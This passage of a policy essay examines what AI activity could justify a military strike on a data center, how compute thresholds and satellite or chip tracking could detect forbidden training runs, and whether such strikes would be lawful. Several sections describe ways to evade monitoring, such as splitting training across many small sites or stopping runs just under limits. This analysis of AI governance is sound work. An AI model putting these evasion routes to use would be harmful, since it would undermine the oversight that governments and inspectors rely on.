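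Iran is so far the only country known to have attacked large commercial data centers, though not to stop an AI training run. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* reports that Iranian drones damaged three Amazon sites in the Middle East on 1 March 2026, after the United States had begun a military operation against Iran. The drones caused structural damage and cut off power, and water from the fire-suppression systems did further harm. Iranian state media said that the Revolutionary Guards had chosen the site in Bahrain because it supported American military and intelligence operations. The attack shows that a state at war may treat a data center as a target, but it is not evidence of whether a state would start a war over a training run.

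The American and Chinese governments have put more effort into talking. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Stokes and Remler urged him to discuss military AI with Xi Jinping. They thought the two countries could agree on measures to prevent accidents without placing unrealistic constraints on new military technology. Trump and Xi discussed AI at the meeting and, according to CNAS, told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. Stokes did not expect much from the next round, due in Washington later in September. He said the best case would be for both sides to find the talks constructive.

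A channel for talks could help in the kind of crisis Stokes wants officials to rehearse, for example if one government blamed the other for a failed training run. But talks alone do not limit what anyone may train, so the channel gives neither country an agreed rule to enforce. Each government still has to decide for itself which of the other's projects it could not tolerate.

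## Which AI activity would justify a strike

A government that threatens force needs a trigger, meaning an activity it will not tolerate. The proposed triggers range from building a large cluster, in Yudkowsky's essay, to AGI itself, in the CNAS report. A government could also act on what it believes a rival intends.

All of these proposals assume that outsiders can detect some stage of progress and interrupt it early enough to matter. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* makes this point about Yudkowsky's proposal. A fair trigger should also be easy for harmless projects to avoid. The table compares five candidate triggers on these points.

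| Trigger | What an outside state could observe | How early | Innocent activity it would catch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Possession of a large cluster | Buildings, cooling equipment, power use, chip sales | Months or years before a model exists | Cloud companies, universities, scientific supercomputers |
| A training run above a FLOP threshold | Very little without inspectors, informants or hackers | Hours to weeks before the run crosses the threshold | Large but harmless models, and runs that overshoot by mistake |
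| A measured capability | Test results for models that outsiders can use | Only after training | Useful models that happen to score well on a worrying test |
| Forbidden research | Publications, hiring, the movements of known researchers | Possibly years ahead | Academic work on cheaper training or better chips |
| Intent to build superintelligence | Public statements, intercepted messages, informants | At any time, even before work begins | Companies that announce more than they can do |

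### The numbers in MIRI's draft

The draft by Scher and colleagues forbids training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires monitoring above 10²². For further training of an existing model, the ban begins at 10²³. Any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents must be kept at a monitored site.

Developers have already passed the main limit. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computation as the limit allows, and training gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI released for anyone to download, took about five times as much. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above the limit in mid-2025. The treaty would let people keep using these models but would prohibit training another like them.

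Scher and colleagues set the ban below the level at which they expect danger, to allow for better algorithms. A safety limit should have such a margin, but the margin makes it harder to justify bombing a country for exceeding the limit, because one that is only slightly over would, by their estimate, probably be training something harmless.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight plans for verifying or enforcing AI agreements, four of which ban training runs above a given size. MIRI's ban is the strictest, while one of the others begins at 10²⁵ FLOP and two begin at 10²⁷. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would be a hundred times MIRI's limit, yet two of the plans would allow it with a license. People who agree that some limit is necessary disagree by a factor of a thousand about where to set it, and a country outside any agreement could hardly guess which figure its rivals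 had in mind.

### How long a forbidden run takes

If an H100 performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, a little above its actual peak, and a training run uses 40% of this, each chip contributes 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. The time needed to reach the limit is the limit divided by this figure and by the number of chips. The last column of the table follows Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis of what outsiders can find when the owner makes no effort to hide the site.

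| H100s | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP | Could outsiders find the site? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | About 5 years | About 5,000 years | Hardly, since even 100 chips fit in a shipping container |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 79 years | With difficulty, since the cooling equipment looks like a hotel's |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 7.9 years | Usually, by satellite |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 9.5 months | Yes |

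Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 chips would take two years, not five, to complete the run. They assume that the run uses 50% of the chips' peak speed and a less precise number format, in which an H100 works twice as fast.

Outsiders would have a month to act against a site that is hard to find, but only seven hours against a large, conspicuous one. Seven hours is too short to confirm a report, let alone ask for an explanation, for which MIRI's own procedure allows five days. Waiting until training is under way at a large site would therefore be too late, and a government determined to prevent the breach would have to treat possession of the chips as grounds to act. Yudkowsky openly did so in his essay, whereas MIRI's draft leaves it unclear whether possession is enough.

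"Too late" here means too late to prevent the breach. Because the limit includes a safety margin, a model does not become dangerous the moment its training exceeds it, and frontier runs last for weeks or months. With 100,000 chips, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 29 days, so outsiders who missed the breach might still stop the run before it finished. If the ban began at 10²⁷ FLOP, they would have more than nine months before a run with the same chips breached it. A higher limit would therefore make "training under way" a workable trigger even for large sites, but it would also permit much more capable models, a risk MIRI is unwilling to take.

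Possession of AI chips is easier to observe, at least at large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a program that searched satellite images for data centers. It found every one in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, and missed all those that used less. They add that analysts have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect further work to reduce the number of chips with unknown owners to around a million.

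Observers can know that somebody has the chips without knowing what they are for. MIRI's definition of a cluster covers a single rack of Nvidia's newer servers and, in the drafters' words, "every supercomputer". It would also include some data centers that intelligence agencies use for work unrelated to AI. Analysts who relied on electricity records could mistake a cryptocurrency mine for an AI site, since both draw a large, steady load. Members of a treaty could clear up such cases by declaring what they own and letting inspectors in. An owner outside the treaty could not use this procedure and might not know that anyone was suspicious.

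### Limits that have to keep falling

If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, it will fall a hundredfold in 4.2 years. If it falls sixfold each year, this will take 2.6 years. Training with 10²² FLOP would then achieve what 10²⁴ achieves now, so a run small enough to escape MIRI's monitoring could produce a model as capable as one trained at the ban's threshold today.

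The actual rate is uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that the computation required halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, a little under threefold a year. The margin of error is 4.5 to 14.3 months, so the hundredfold fall could take from 2.5 to 7.9 years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives twofold to sixfold a year, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites about sixfold for modern models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found anything from no improvement to fiftyfold, depending on the family of models, and about ninefold for the models with the most efficient algorithms. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), another paper from MIRI, cites figures as high as sixtyfold, at which the hundredfold fall would take less than 14 months.

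The limit on chips would have to fall as well. With threefold annual progress, a limit of 16 H100s would have to drop to a single chip in about two and a half years. Hidden sites would also become harder to detect. If a dangerous model needed 100,000 chips today, it would need 10,000 in about two years, and soon afterwards it would fit into a site that satellites may miss. Koopmanschap and Barten call the size at which a measure stops working its *enforcement breaking point*, and they expect the search for hidden sites to stop working before chip tracking or inspections do.

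These calculations assume that progress is steady and equally fast for runs of every size, which is doubtful. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) contrasts a common estimate of a 22,000-fold gain over ten years with a gain of perhaps only twentyfold for very small runs. Those runs used 10¹⁶ FLOP, a million times less than MIRI's monitoring threshold, so the finding may not apply to the runs that matter here. The paper also attributes most of the gain at larger scales to one change, the adoption of the transformer, which is the design behind most current language models. Scher and colleagues credit the transformer with a 7.2-fold saving, worth nearly two years of ordinary progress. A limit that has looked safe for years might therefore become obsolete within months.

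MIRI's draft would restrict the research that causes this drift, and if the restrictions worked, the same limits could stay in place for longer. In case they don't, the draft would also let the head of the treaty's technical body lower the limits immediately in an emergency, for up to thirty days before the Executive Council had to approve the change. A site that complied one week could then be in breach the next without its owner doing anything new. A non-member would have no say in the change but might still be attacked for exceeding the new limit.

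### Capability, research and intent

Capability is a poor trigger for an airstrike, even though it is what people fear, because nobody can measure it until the model exists, and by then a strike may be pointless. Barnett notes that the weights of the largest openly available models take up only about a terabyte, that developers routinely save many copies during training, and that no one knows how to prove to another government that every copy is gone.

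Outsiders can test only the models they have access to, and a government could keep its best model secret. Tests also miss important abilities. Barnett writes that it is hard to translate a test score into a level of risk, and harder still to use it to set a clear red line. He suspects that governments may recognize a point of no return only after passing it.

Tests are more useful inside a treaty. The technical body in MIRI's proposed treaty could pause a run if a partly trained model showed worrying abilities, and could test smaller models to decide whether the training limits were still low enough. A mistaken pause would delay a developer for some time, so inspectors could order one on fairly weak evidence.

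Forbidden research would give the earliest warning. MIRI's draft restricts research on cheaper or more powerful general-purpose training, on ways to train outside monitored sites, and on better AI chips. Outsiders could follow publications and notice when well-known scientists stopped publishing or changed jobs. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and that only hundreds of people are critical. But they concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers might be enough to develop a new approach to AI.

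It is also unclear what a strike against research would hit. Delaney includes the assassination of leading AI researchers among the steps a fearful rival might take. Treating research as grounds for a strike would tend to invite such attacks, because the knowledge is in people's heads. The same discoveries also make both dangerous and medical models cheaper to build.

Hendrycks and Khoja's intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do all the research on their successors, is a narrower research trigger. AI companies already use their models for some of this work, so the shift to full automation would be a matter of degree. A project would still nominally have a human in charge if an engineer approved every suggestion without reading it. An intelligence recursion might also stay below a compute threshold. Barnett points out that models able to automate AI research could improve algorithms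 quickly just by running, without anyone training a new model.

Basing strikes on intent seems fairer in one respect, because it separates people who want superintelligence from those who merely own chips. But many AI companies say openly that they aim to surpass humans at all cognitive tasks, as Scher and colleagues note, so a government that acted on such statements would have grounds to attack companies that have no prospect of succeeding. It would also overlook a project that created superintelligence by accident, which MIRI's draft treaty is supposed to prevent as well. Intent is also easy to conceal and easy to allege. The draft presumes intent whenever someone breaks the training limits without permission, which in effect replaces intent with a compute threshold.

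### Five hard cases

A cloud company that has 50,000 H100s and only runs existing models for its customers would set off only one of the five triggers, possession. MIRI would let it continue under inspection. Training currently needs much faster connections between chips than running a model does, so inspectors could require slower cables to hinder training or watch the network traffic to detect it. An outsider with satellite images could do neither. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that even inspectors may find it harder to tell training from running models as methods converge.

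The company's work is not necessarily harmless either. A model can often solve harder problems if it uses more computation while answering, but *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the existing compute thresholds it examined covers this use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites the computation used in initial training as a proxy that went wrong, because reinforcement learning and computation while answering have become more important.

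In reinforcement learning, a developer has an existing model attempt many tasks, scores the attempts, and adjusts the weights to favor whatever worked. Much of the computation can go into the attempts, so the work may look to an outsider like the cloud company's. MIRI's limit of 10²³ FLOP applies here. On the assumptions above, 1,000 H100s would reach it in 2.9 days and 100,000 in 42 minutes. A company adapting a model to its customers' needs might exceed the limit without making the model dangerous, while a project that stayed below it might still make a model considerably more capable. According to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), teaching a model to make good use of computation while answering can take very little extra training.

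A developer could also stop just below the limit and then start another run on the same model. MIRI's inspectors would notice, because they have to approve every run above 10²² FLOP, but outsiders probably wouldn't. *Beyond Training* describes a proposal for the European Union's AI Act that would add up the computation from all of a model's rounds of training, so that developers who report honestly couldn't avoid the limit by splitting up their runs.

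A developer could also divide 1,000 chips among 63 sites, with no more than 16 at each. If the slower connections caused no delay, which is optimistic, the group would still reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days. MIRI's draft treaty counts chips that work together over a network as one cluster, so this would violate it, but each site might be just a room in an ordinary building. Reinforcement learning suits this arrangement because the sites need to exchange fewer updates. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. Both measures require help from the government of the country where the chips are. A foreign government would have to rely on spies and informants, and even if it learned of the project, it would have 63 targets instead of one.

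Inspectors may be unable to enter a military cluster even if it is easy to see. MIRI's draft treaty lets sensitive sites rely more on automated monitoring and give foreign inspectors less access. If that does not provide enough assurance, the owners must switch the chips off and let the treaty's inspectors confirm that they stay off. Outside a treaty, a rival might treat a refusal to admit anyone as evidence of guilt, but it would be weak evidence because armed forces keep foreigners out of most of their facilities. If refusal justified an attack, it would also justify attacking American military data centers as much as Chinese ones.

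The last case is a permitted project that exceeds its limit by mistake, perhaps because an engineer miscounted the operations or repeated part of a run after a failure. A run on 100,000 chips that should have stopped at 10²⁴ FLOP would be ten percent over the limit 42 minutes later. Under MIRI's draft, any government that discovers a run above the limit must report and halt it, and the technical body decides whether it may resume. Calling the operator would do more good than a strike, and whether the operator stopped when told to would be better evidence of intent than the number of operations. But a dishonest operator could gain time by claiming a mistake, promising to stop, and finishing the run while talks continued.

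### How sure a government would have to be

MIRI's draft doesn't define "credible evidence", so an invented example may help show how much would be needed. Suppose there are 1,000 data centers large enough to matter, and exactly one is doing forbidden training. That total is within the range Koopmanschap and Barten cite for sites above 10 megawatts. Suppose also that intelligence analysts have a 95% chance of flagging the forbidden site and a 2% chance of flagging any innocent one. They would flag about 20 innocent sites, so any flagged site would have less than a 5% chance of being the one doing forbidden training. To be 90% sure about a flagged site, they would have to flag innocent sites at a rate of no more than about one in 9,500.

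Whether 5% is enough depends on how bad each kind of error is. A government that attacks an innocent data center kills people, destroys property that may be worth billions, and risks a war. A government that wrongly holds back lets a forbidden project continue. Suppose that missing a real project is *k* times as bad as attacking an innocent site, and that a strike would succeed. Attacking then does less expected harm than holding back if the probability of guilt exceeds 1/(1 + *k*). If the errors are equally bad, the government needs to be more than 50% sure. If missing a project is 100 times as bad, about 1% is enough, and the government would bomb every flagged site in the example, even though about 20 of the 21 would be innocent.

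For someone who believes that a single forbidden run could kill everyone, *k* is so large that almost any suspicion justifies an attack. This is a good reason not to let the most frightened government set the standard. The formula also oversimplifies the choice. A forbidden run may well do no harm, which lowers *k*. Each mistaken attack is likely to make the next one more harmful, because victims may retaliate and other countries may stop cooperating. A government also usually has options between bombing and waiting, such as demanding an inspection, which has few downsides and may tell it much more about the site before it has to decide.

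Better instruments would reduce the uncertainty, but governments would still have to decide how much of it to accept. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) gives the example of the early 1963 talks on banning nuclear tests, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but each government's number was a political judgment about how much doubt it could accept. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that would have required inspections.

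Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would settle in advance what counts as a serious breach and its consequences, and would declare every training run above a certain size before it began. A large run would be acceptable if its owner declared it and accepted monitoring. Failure to declare a run is a better trigger for a strike than the run's size, because honest developers can easily declare their runs and because not doing so is some evidence of bad intent. But the rule would bind only countries that had agreed to it, and outsiders would still have to detect undeclared runs.

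### The dispute over vague red lines

MAIM has no agreed list of forbidden activities. MIRI criticized it for "unclear and unmonitorable red lines", and Wildeford and Delaney made similar criticisms. Delaney explains that the United States, as the leading country, could take advantage of this by adding chips and enlarging its training runs so gradually that no single step gave China an obvious reason to intervene. This could happen with little planning, because the computation used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

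Hendrycks and Khoja reply that they do name a red line, the intelligence recursion, and that deterrence can work without an exact one. Laws often use terms such as "reasonable" without defining them, and people still obey. They consider tax law, which avoids such terms, particularly fragile. They agree that a red line can be too vague, and give "AGI" as an example. They would start with a rough limit and have governments narrow it through continuing talks about how each would respond to particular developments. If the talks failed, an early and limited act of sabotage would show the other side that it had crossed a line. Delaney adds that Russia does not know exactly what would get one of its jets shot down near NATO countries, and that this uncertainty restrains it.

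In that example, both sides know where the border is and can follow the jet on radar, so only the response is uncertain. With an AI project, a rival may not know whether the forbidden act has happened. The comparison with law has a similar problem. Courts have worked out what "reasonable" means over many cases, and one wrong decision does limited harm. Governments would have to learn what "recursion" means from a few crises between nuclear powers.

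Talks could do much to clarify which AI activity would justify a strike. American and Chinese officials could agree on a compute threshold, define how much human supervision AI research must have, and revise both as methods improve. Monitoring compliance would still require inspections or very good spying, however well the red line was defined.

David Abecassis of MIRI argued that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before rivals could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that they expect it to take longer. Even if the recursion comes too close to superintelligence to serve as a red line, they write, monitoring could help states commit to earlier red lines with a wider safety margin. But an earlier red line would also cover more harmless work. The earliest one that satellites can check is possession of a large cluster, which every company that trains frontier models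 already has.

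## Whether such a strike could be lawful

Even a government that was certain of a forbidden training run in another country would need a legal right to bomb the building. The strike would have to satisfy both the UN Charter, which governs when a state may use force at all, and the law of armed conflict, which governs what it may attack once fighting has begun.

### The ban on force and its exceptions

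Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another. In the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, the law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen list three exceptions. A state may use force if the affected state consents, if the Security Council authorizes it under Chapter VII, or if it is acting in self-defense. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs".

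The UN Charter's ban on threats of force is a problem for deterrence. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that declaring readiness to use force is unlawful if using it would be. Yudkowsky and MIRI want states to announce in advance that they would destroy a forbidden data center, and Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to explain their escalation ladders to each other. If the strike had no legal basis, the announcement could breach the Charter before any attack took place. Governments threaten one another fairly often, though, and courts seldom get to rule on these threats.

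### How close an attack must be

Lawyers disagree about how early self-defense may begin. The strictest reading of Article 51 requires an attack to be already in progress. Other lawyers also allow force against an imminent attack. They take their standard from the case of the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces burned in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. In the dispute that followed, the American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, wrote that the need for self-defense must be "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

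Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, considers this too rigid for modern weapons. In the Lieber Institute's *Israel's Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* (2025), he defends a "last window of opportunity" test. It permits force if an adversary is irrevocably committed to attacking, is capable of it, and will soon be impossible to stop. If any condition is missing, Schmitt calls the strike preventive and agrees that it has no legal basis without Security Council authorization.

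Opinio Juris' *The "Last Window of Opportunity" Test Is Not the Law* (2025) counts at most four states that have claimed such a right: the United States, Britain, Australia and probably Israel. The 120 members of the Non-Aligned Movement have repeatedly rejected any widening of Article 51. A new rule of customary law needs general acceptance, so four states are far too few, however powerful.

The post also argues that the test is too easy to stretch. When Schmitt condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, he listed an actual capability to attack among the requirements. In 2025 he thought it might be enough that Iran was likely to acquire a nuclear weapon soon. According to the post, this leaves unclear how soon and how likely the acquisition must be.

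### Osirak and Iran

Israel justified its 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor as anticipatory self-defense. The UN Security Council condemned the attack in *Resolution 487 (1981)* as a "clear violation" of the UN Charter, called on Israel to refrain from any more such attacks or threats, and found that Iraq deserved redress. All fifteen members, including the United States, voted for the resolution.

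The Council also took Iraq's conduct into account. Iraq, unlike Israel, had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors had testified that its safeguards were working. The Council called the attack a serious threat to the whole inspection system. A state that bombed a data center under international inspection would face the same criticism. An owner that had refused all inspections would get less sympathy, but that refusal would not be an armed attack.

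Israel's 2007 strike in Syria caused little public protest. In the Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025), Terry Gill, a professor emeritus of military law in Amsterdam, argues that this muted reaction did not create a right to destroy a hostile country's weapons program. Israel and Syria both kept quiet about the attack, and other states' silence does not show that they accepted a new rule. Lawyers also widely regard the ban on force as a peremptory norm, which states cannot set aside by private agreement. A new exception would need the support of nearly all states.

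The argument resumed in June 2025, when Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Marko Milanovic, a legal scholar quoted by Middle East Eye, called Israel's attack "almost certainly illegal". Gill thought the strikes resembled preventive war, partly because negotiations with Iran were continuing. Schmitt found a plausible case on both sides. The Lieber Institute's *Assessing the Legality of Israel's Action Against Iran Under International Law* defended Israel's attack as a lawful response to an imminent attack.

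Amichai Cohen and Yuval Shany defended Israel's strikes on Iran in Just Security's *A New War or a New Stage in an Ongoing War*. They accepted that preventive self-defense is unlawful, but argued that Israel and Iran had been at war since at least October 2023, through Iran's proxies and in direct exchanges of fire. In their view, Israel therefore did not need a new justification for each attack and only had to keep its use of force necessary and proportionate. The United States Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 June 2025* (2025) similarly called Israel's strikes the latest stage of an existing conflict, and described the American strikes as collective self-defense of Israel.

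This argument would not help the United States justify bombing a Chinese data center, or China justify bombing an American one, because there is no ongoing war between them that the strike could be part of.

Washington claimed self-defense again in March 2026, after it and Israel had started a larger war against Iran (McBrien 2026, *U.S. Submits Article 51 Letter on 'Operation Epic Fury' to UNSC*). The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* countered that neither self-defense nor Security Council authorization applied. Such claims of self-defense may eventually loosen the rules on using force if enough other states accept them, but so far there is little sign that they do.

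### Is a training run an armed attack?

Corn and Jensen concluded that China's development of AI is "extremely unlikely" to amount to a use of force or an imminent armed attack against the United States. In their view, this rules out a response in self-defense. However, they were considering competition between great powers, not a system that might kill everyone.

A lawyer for the attacking government could build a better case on Schmitt's test. Anyone who has a finished model can copy it, so the training run may be the last chance to stop it. Schmitt made a similar point about Iran, which could have hidden a completed bomb deep underground. He would also give a state more leeway when its existence is at stake. He cites the International Court of Justice, which would not rule out even the use of nuclear weapons by a state whose survival was in danger. If a state may act early to prevent its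 own destruction, it seems odd to make it wait when the danger is to all of humanity.

A state claiming self-defense would struggle to show who is about to attack. If the fear is domination, the rival must have decided to use its AI in an armed attack, and wanting to be stronger is not enough. If the fear is that nobody can control the AI, the government training it has no plan to attack anyone and would be among the victims. An armed attack may not require intent, so missiles launched by an escaped AI could perhaps count as one. But the state that wanted to strike first would have to show that such an attack was imminent and that the country it planned to bomb would be responsible for it. Article 51 does not permit force against a danger alone. For example, it gives states no right to bomb a neighbor's laboratory because it might leak a lethal virus.

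The probability of catastrophe is a further obstacle, because Schmitt requires an attack that is "almost certainly going to occur". Yudkowsky's estimate of 99.5% would meet this standard if he were right, but the 10% that many researchers accept would not. A 10% chance of eight billion deaths may be a strong moral reason to act, but acting on it lawfully would require a rule of self-defense that weighs the size of a harm as well as its likelihood, and states have not adopted one.

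No general rule of international law forbids the training itself. In *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, Lubin (2025) criticizes international law for concentrating on the start and conduct of wars and neglecting the peacetime development of military technology. This gap favors the state training the model, because only its attacker needs permission.

A government might therefore do better to concede that its strike was unlawful and ask other states to excuse it. Gill thinks states have sometimes excused unlawful force, and his possible examples are the American naval quarantine of Cuba in 1962, NATO's bombing over Kosovo in 1999, and the 2007 strike in Syria. In each, he argues, there was virtually no prospect of a negotiated settlement, and the force used was limited to what the emergency required. A strike on one building might be excused if its owner had spent months rejecting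 talks and inspections. A strike made within the seven hours that 100,000 chips need to pass MIRI's limit would be much harder to excuse, since nobody would have had time to negotiate.

Hacking is easier to justify. Corn and Jensen think that corrupting a rival's training data would usually fall short of a use of force, so the attacker would not need to claim self-defense. The attacker would still have to respect the rule against intervention, which forbids a state from coercing another on matters the other is entitled to decide for itself. They would judge an operation by its intended result, so sabotage that only slowed a project might be lawful, while sabotage meant to dictate China's AI policy might not be. This test is a problem for MAIM, which is supposed to make governments give up certain projects.

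### What members could and could not agree to

Under Article 34 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not accepted it. The parties to MIRI's proposed treaty could promise one another to stop training large models, but that would not make the same training illegal in a country that stayed out. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, duties under the Charter also prevail over those under any other treaty. The parties would claim a right of self-defense under Article XII of MIRI's treaty, but they cannot enlarge that right at an outsider's expense by declaring among themselves that superintelligence threatens them all.

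If members bombed an outsider's data center, the outsider would normally be the victim of an armed attack. It could defend itself with necessary and proportionate force and ask its allies to help. Schmitt notes that states generally have no right to resist lawful self-defense, so the attackers' allies could not lawfully help them fight off a proportionate response.

Consent would matter more if one member struck a site in another. A government that invites foreign aircraft to destroy a cluster on its territory, perhaps because a criminal group controls the site, cannot complain under Article 2(4). Consent given years in advance is less reliable. African Union members agreed in the Union's founding treaty that it may intervene in a member state in cases of genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity. But the Union's assembly must decide on any such intervention, whereas Article XII would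 let any single member act.

A government might object to a strike that an earlier government had agreed to by treaty, and lawyers disagree about whether the earlier signature would still count as consent. In 1974 Turkey relied on a 1960 treaty to justify invading Cyprus, but the Cypriot government denied that the treaty allowed military force. A treaty that barred members from ever withdrawing their consent would also be hard to reconcile with the peremptory ban on force. MIRI's attempt to allow attacks on former members is even more doubtful, because those states would have left the treaty that contained their consent.

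A treaty would give its members a stronger legal basis for milder measures. If a member trained a model above the treaty's limit, it would breach a legal obligation to the others. They could then respond with countermeasures, which are acts that would normally be unlawful, such as suspending a trade agreement or perhaps some hacking, as long as they did not use force.

### The veto

The Security Council could authorize a strike that no state could justify as self-defense. It needs to find only a threat to the peace, not an actual or imminent armed attack, and it could decide that a training run was such a threat. The authorization would also cover a strike on a state that had never joined an AI treaty, as long as that state belonged to the UN, because all UN members have accepted the Council's powers.

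A Security Council resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States) can veto it. All five might agree to act against a small country with smuggled chips, especially if they had joined a treaty against large training runs themselves. But China and the United States would each veto an attack on their own data centers, and probably one on a close ally's. The Council therefore would not authorize a strike in the cases that MAIM and the CNAS report are mainly about.

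If the United States bombed a data center without Security Council authorization, it could veto any resolution condemning the strike. The strike would still be illegal, but the Council could not penalize the United States for it.

### The attacks on Amazon's data centers

Once fighting has begun, the law of armed conflict applies to both sides, no matter who started it. The clearest real case is Iran's attack on three Amazon sites on 1 March 2026, a day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Drones directly hit two of the sites, both in the United Arab Emirates. Amazon told AP that a drone landed near the third, in Bahrain, and it remains unclear whether Iran was aiming at the building.

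Two of Amazon's three UAE zones went offline, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services* reports that about 60 Amazon services were disrupted. People in the region had trouble using banking, payment and delivery apps, and the UAE sites had still not fully recovered on 11 March.

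Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* sets out the legal test. A data center is a civilian object, which no one may attack, unless it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying it would offer a definite military advantage at the time. If in doubt, the attacker must treat it as civilian.

The American military is a large customer of Amazon's cloud business, but a contract with the company does not make all its buildings lawful targets, because the particular building has to serve the military. Amnesty International's *Deadly drone strikes on Bahrain and Saudi Arabia may constitute war crimes* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a tanker that Iran struck on 2 March. The ship had once been under contract to carry fuel for American forces, but it was in a civilian repair yard when it was hit, so Amnesty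 considers it a civilian object.

No public evidence shows that any army was using the Amazon sites, and American rules generally require contractors to keep military data in the United States or on American bases. Iranian state television claimed that the Revolutionary Guards had attacked the sites "to identify the role of these centres" in the enemy's military and intelligence work. According to Just Security, an attacker has to establish a site's military role before attacking it. It concludes that the strikes were unlawful if the sites had no current or almost certain future military use, but that the public facts don't allow a definitive verdict. Better intelligence might not have settled the matter for Iran, because even cloud companies may not know what a given data center is being used for, as a lawyer told The Intercept (2026).

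### Hospitals and banks

If an army runs its targeting software in a data center that also stores hospital records and processes bank payments, the building would probably be a military objective. The attacker would still have to take feasible precautions and follow the rule of proportionality, which prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.

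Just Security describes two views on attacking a building that holds both military and civilian servers. On the American and Israeli view, the whole building becomes a military objective, and the attacker can ignore damage to the civilian servers. The International Committee of the Red Cross would count that damage, and would require a less destructive method if one was feasible, such as a cyberattack on the military servers alone.

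On either view, the attacker must count foreseeable deaths and injuries outside the building. If patients would die because a hospital lost its records, their deaths would weigh against the attack. Bank customers' loss of access to their accounts would not count unless it led to physical harm, such as severe hunger. Lawyers have not settled whether the loss of a service can count when nobody is hurt. An attacker would struggle to predict these effects, since outsiders rarely know which hospitals and banks depend on a particular site.

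SMEX, a digital rights group, argues that data centers should never be lawful targets. This would change the law, and a country would find the change hard to accept if its enemy's army ran operations on commercial servers.

### The training cluster as a target

The table applies Just Security's criteria to several kinds of data center in a war that has already begun.

| What the data center does | Would it be a lawful target? |
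| --- | --- |
| Runs AI that an army uses in its operations | Yes, if the expected civilian harm is not excessive |
| Trains a model that an army will almost certainly use in the war | Probably, because a planned military use counts |
| Once trained a model that an army now runs elsewhere | No, because destroying it would not affect the fighting |
| Trains a commercial model that no army plans to use | No, even if the model might turn out to be dangerous |

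In the International Bar Association's *Airstrikes on Iran*, a lawyer argued that one of the Iranian nuclear sites the United States bombed in 2025 was an unlawful target because it had no role in the fighting and would not contain a weapon for months or years. A half-trained model is in much the same position, unless an army is already waiting to use it.

A government that feared domination by a rival could at least argue that the rival wanted the model for military purposes. That argument would be harder to make if the government feared loss of control, because a system that escaped from its owners would not be helping anyone's army. Saving humanity from extinction is also not a military advantage in the ordinary sense. MIRI's reason for striking is therefore harder to justify under the law of targeting than the CNAS report's, although MIRI, unlike the report, is trying to establish a legal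 basis for using force.

A site used only for training would probably store no hospital records, so an attack on it would harm fewer people elsewhere. The attacker would still have to count the deaths of its staff, who would be civilians. The attacker would also need to be much more certain of its target than some of the arithmetic about extinction would require. Under the law of armed conflict, it would have to presume that a site with a 5% chance of hosting unsanctioned training, like those in the earlier example, was civilian.

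Article XII is also looser than customary law on civilian harm, because under it the needs of the mission can override the duty to limit that harm. Under customary law, an attacker would have to call off an attack that would cause excessive civilian harm, even if the mission then failed.

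## Whether stopping a training run could be worth risking nuclear war

International law has no rule of self-defense that weighs how bad a harm would be as well as how likely it is. The moral argument for a strike does weigh both. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A training run may cause human extinction.
2. A strike on the data center would lower that risk.
3. A nuclear war, however terrible, would probably leave survivors, so it would be less bad than extinction.
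4. Some added risk of nuclear war is therefore worth accepting to stop the run.

The conclusion is close to Yudkowsky's claim in TIME that nuclear-armed allies should be willing to run "some risk of nuclear exchange". It is hard to reject when stated this vaguely, because "some" could mean one in a billion. A government deciding whether to strike would need to know how much risk is acceptable, which depends on four quantities.

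### The comparison

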